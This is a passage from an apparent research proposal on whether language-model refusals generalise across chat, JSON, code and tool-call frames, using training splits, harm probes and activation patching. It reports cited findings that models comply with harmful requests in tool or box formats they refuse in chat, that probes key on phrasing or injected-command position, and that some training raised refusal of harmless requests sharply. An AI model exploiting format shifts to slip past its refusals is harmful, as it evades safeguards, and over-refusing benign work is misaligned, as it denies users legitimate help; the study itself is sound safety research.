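| Fraud | Refusals in training | Test only | Test only |
| Stalking | Test only | Refusals in training | Test only |
| Counterfeiting | Test only | Test only | Test only |

Training would also include benign requests about fraud and stalking in both chat and JSON, with ordinary answers, so that neither the topic nor the format alone predicts a refusal. It must leave out all harmful examples from the "test only" cells, because answers to them would teach compliance. This stage should also contain no code, so that code stays held out. A second run would swap fraud and stalking, in case one is easier to recognise. A third would include only the chat refusals, to measure their effect alone.

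| Explanation | Fraud in JSON, after chat refusals only | Fraud in JSON, after both sets of refusals | All three harms in code | Benign requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-bound | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Frame-bound | Complies | Mostly complies | Complies | Answers |
| Gated | Complies | Refuses | Complies | Answers |
| Usual wording | Refuses if the words are familiar | Refuses if the words are familiar | Refuses if the words are familiar | Refuses |

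The third column separates frame-bound from gated refusal. A gated model already detects fraud in JSON, so training it to refuse stalking requests there should make it refuse fraud requests too. A frame-bound model doesn't detect harm in JSON and would mostly learn to refuse stalking requests. This prediction is less certain than the others, since the model might learn a general idea of harm from the stalking examples.

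### How close existing training studies come

Shayegani and colleagues ran something like the "chat refusals only" condition. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on different mixtures of training data and tested each version on direct harm and on robot safety, which none of the mixtures covered. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests in MOSSBench, a separate test that requires written answers.

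| Refusals in training | Direct harm: box | Direct harm: written | Robot safety: box | Robot safety: written | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 78.0% | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Written form only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Box form only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Training on written-form refusals made the model refuse more in the written form and even less in the box form, which contradicts the prediction that refusal depends on harmful content. Training on box-form refusals raised refusal in both forms, including on the new subject, so the learned refusal was not tied to one kind of harm.

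Shayegani and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals fail to carry over from written answers to boxes. This conclusion calls for caution because the written-form mixture had only 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the box-form mixture. They reply that 20 were enough to raise written refusal, but the model already refused most of those requests in writing, so it may have needed less training to refuse in that form.

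The rest of the data is a more serious problem. Every mixture in the table also contained 1,548 ordinary requests for a box, all answered normally, to preserve the model's ability to locate objects. In the written-form mixture, therefore, no request for a box was refused. The model could have learned that such requests always get a box, which would explain why it refused box requests less often than it originally did.

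It is also uncertain whether refusal transferred from boxes to writing. The original model could already refuse in writing, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency. Some of the increase may also be indiscriminate, because the box-form mixture had no benign written examples and the refusal rate for harmless requests rose to 55.0%. When the researchers removed the benign safety examples from the full mixture, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful box requests, but also every benign one in the stereotype test.

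Nawal and colleagues trained three models on written refusals, which reduced their harmful tool calls. The training data contained no tool calls, so it did not teach the models to always make a call when a request involves a tool. This could be why their refusals carried over and those in the image study did not, although the models and tasks also differ.

The two studies cover much of the design, but neither assigns different harms to different frames or tests a third frame that was absent from training. Both start with models that already refuse. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing written refusals, tool refusals and a combination of the two, using equal amounts of training data for each, which would remove the 20-to-100 imbalance.

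### Does a harm probe work in another frame?

A probe can help show whether a model that complies outside chat has registered the harm. It turns an activation h into an estimated probability that the request is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and the offset b come from training examples. The experimenter fits the probe on chat requests and applies it, unchanged, to different requests in JSON. A probe fitted in JSON serves as a comparison. If the chat probe fails but the JSON one succeeds, the model still represents harm in JSON, only in a different form.

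However, a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench's harmful requests.

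Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe classified only 20.6% of these cleaned AdvBench requests as harmless, but 96.0% after the researchers paraphrased them. The probe had evidently learned how people phrase harmful requests. A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

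The probe's result doesn't prove that the models lack a representation of harm. The harmless training examples came from general instruction and question sets, so the probe could separate them from the harmful ones by phrasing alone. Using minimal pairs, which differ in harmfulness but have nearly the same wording, would largely remove that shortcut, and a baseline classifier that uses only word counts would show how much of it was left.

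A probe meant to detect harm can also end up detecting the frame. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a direction that carried over well between styles of injected instruction (commands planted in an agent's input). But the direction also flagged harmless commands in the same position 98% of the time, so it mostly detected the presence of an inserted command. Malicious and benign goals were still separable when the surrounding text stayed fixed and only the goal varied. A chat probe tested on JSON should therefore be tested on benign JSON requests too, because otherwise good performance may only mean that it has detected the format.

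Choosing the layer can also leak information from the test data. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fits its probes and picks the best layer using only English prompts, then tests on other languages. A test across frames should likewise fit the probe and make every choice, including which layer to use, on chat prompts alone before testing on JSON prompts.

Two studies have already applied directions fitted on chat prompts to prompts with tools. Both include Llama 3.1 8B, and both use AUC to measure how well the directions separate harmful from benign requests.

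| Study | Fitted and tested in chat | Fitted in chat, tested with tools | Fitted and tested with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.927 | 0.740 | 0.834 |
| *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 |

Fitting a new direction on prompts with tools recovers roughly half or more of the loss, so the harm signal partly changes direction and partly weakens. Prompt length is not the main cause, since Pan and colleagues still got 0.916 in chat after padding the prompt with harmless text to about the length of the one with tools. Llama's results therefore fit a mixture of gated and frame-bound refusal better than either alone.

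### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Frame-bound and gated refusal can be written as two versions of one formula. If s is the harm score and θ the score at which the model refuses half the time in frame f, then

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\big(k_f\,(s - \theta_f)\big)$$

where k sets how sharply refusal rises with the score. In a frame-bound model, s falls outside chat and θ stays the same. In a gated model, s stays the same and θ rises.

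In the tool study, θ was higher with tools than in chat. With tools, the 50% refusal point lay within the range of scores for harmful requests in all eight models. In chat, it lay below that range in five models, so those five usually refused even the harmful requests with the lowest scores.

This reading assumes that scores from the two frames are comparable, which is doubtful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a harm probe's decision threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another, even though probes trained on a base model ranked requests about equally well in its chat and reasoning versions. In the tool study, adding tools moved activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. Such a general shift would change every score without changing how harmful the model represents a request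 to be. Subtracting the average score of benign requests in each frame from that frame's scores would remove most of the shift.

### Copying the signal across

Suppose a model refuses a request in chat and complies with it in JSON. To test whether a harm or refusal signal makes the difference, the experimenter runs both versions, then copies part of the chat activation into the JSON run:

$$h' = h_{\text{JSON}} + VV^{\top}(h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{JSON}})$$

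The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the patch leaves everything outside their span unchanged. With one column, this is the patch that Gupta and colleagues used. Several columns could capture a signal that a single direction misses.

The experiment needs one patch that copies the harm signal at the end of the request and a separate patch that copies the refusal signal just before the reply. If the model had failed to detect the harm in JSON, copying the harm signal should restore refusal. If it had detected the harm but not acted on it, copying the harm signal should do little, while copying the refusal signal should restore refusal. Neither patch should change the answers when applied to benign pairs, and patches along random directions should have no effect.

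Gupta and colleagues' patch restored only some refusals, and it can't distinguish these two cases. At the patched position, the directions for harmful requests and refused requests were similar (cosines of 0.69 to 0.86), so the patch probably carried some of each signal. The patch may have failed in Llama 3.1 70B because the model used a different direction when it had tools, since the chat and tool directions had a cosine of only 0.21. This can't be the whole explanation, because the patch also left most of Qwen's unsafe calls in place, even though Qwen's two directions were much closer (0.74).

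Nawal and colleagues got a cleaner refusal direction by comparing refusals with compliant replies when no tool was present. Compared with steering along a random direction, steering along this one changed the rate of harmful tool calls in four models. The effects ranged from a fall of 71.4 percentage points in Mistral Nemo to a rise of 11.9 in Qwen 2.5. A refusal signal from chat can evidently affect tool calls, but the effect varies by model.

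Another experiment is to undo the effect of the frame. Pan and colleagues measured the average change that JSON tool descriptions cause in Llama 3.1 8B's activations on harmful requests, then subtracted it while the model responded. Refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. When they doubled the strength of the subtraction, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. The prompts stayed the same, so the model still had enough information to refuse many of these requests. This is some of the best causal evidence for a gate. However, the experiment used only harmful requests, and the subtraction could also have made the model refuse benign ones.

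### Results that would refute each explanation

| Explanation | Chat-fitted harm probe in a new frame | Patch that should restore refusal | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-bound | Still works | None needed | A transfer ratio well below 1 despite equal harm and a way to decline |
| Frame-bound | Works poorly, as does a newly fitted probe | Harm signal | A ratio near 1 in held-out frames, or a full-strength harm signal where the model complies |
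| Gated | Still works, or a newly fitted probe does | Refusal signal | No readable harm signal where the model complies, or a refusal patch that does no better than a random one |
| Usual wording | Follows the words | None needed if the words stay the same | Equal refusal of mild and alarming harmful requests, with few refusals of alarming benign ones |

A failed patch is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or too few directions. A low transfer ratio is stronger evidence if the benign refusal rate shows which kind of failure it is.

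The results should also be reported separately for each kind of harm, since more than one explanation may apply to the same model. The behavioural test would use 300 harmful and 300 benign requests for each of three harms, each in two wordings and three frames. That makes 10,800 prompts, a smaller experiment than *Mind the GAP*.
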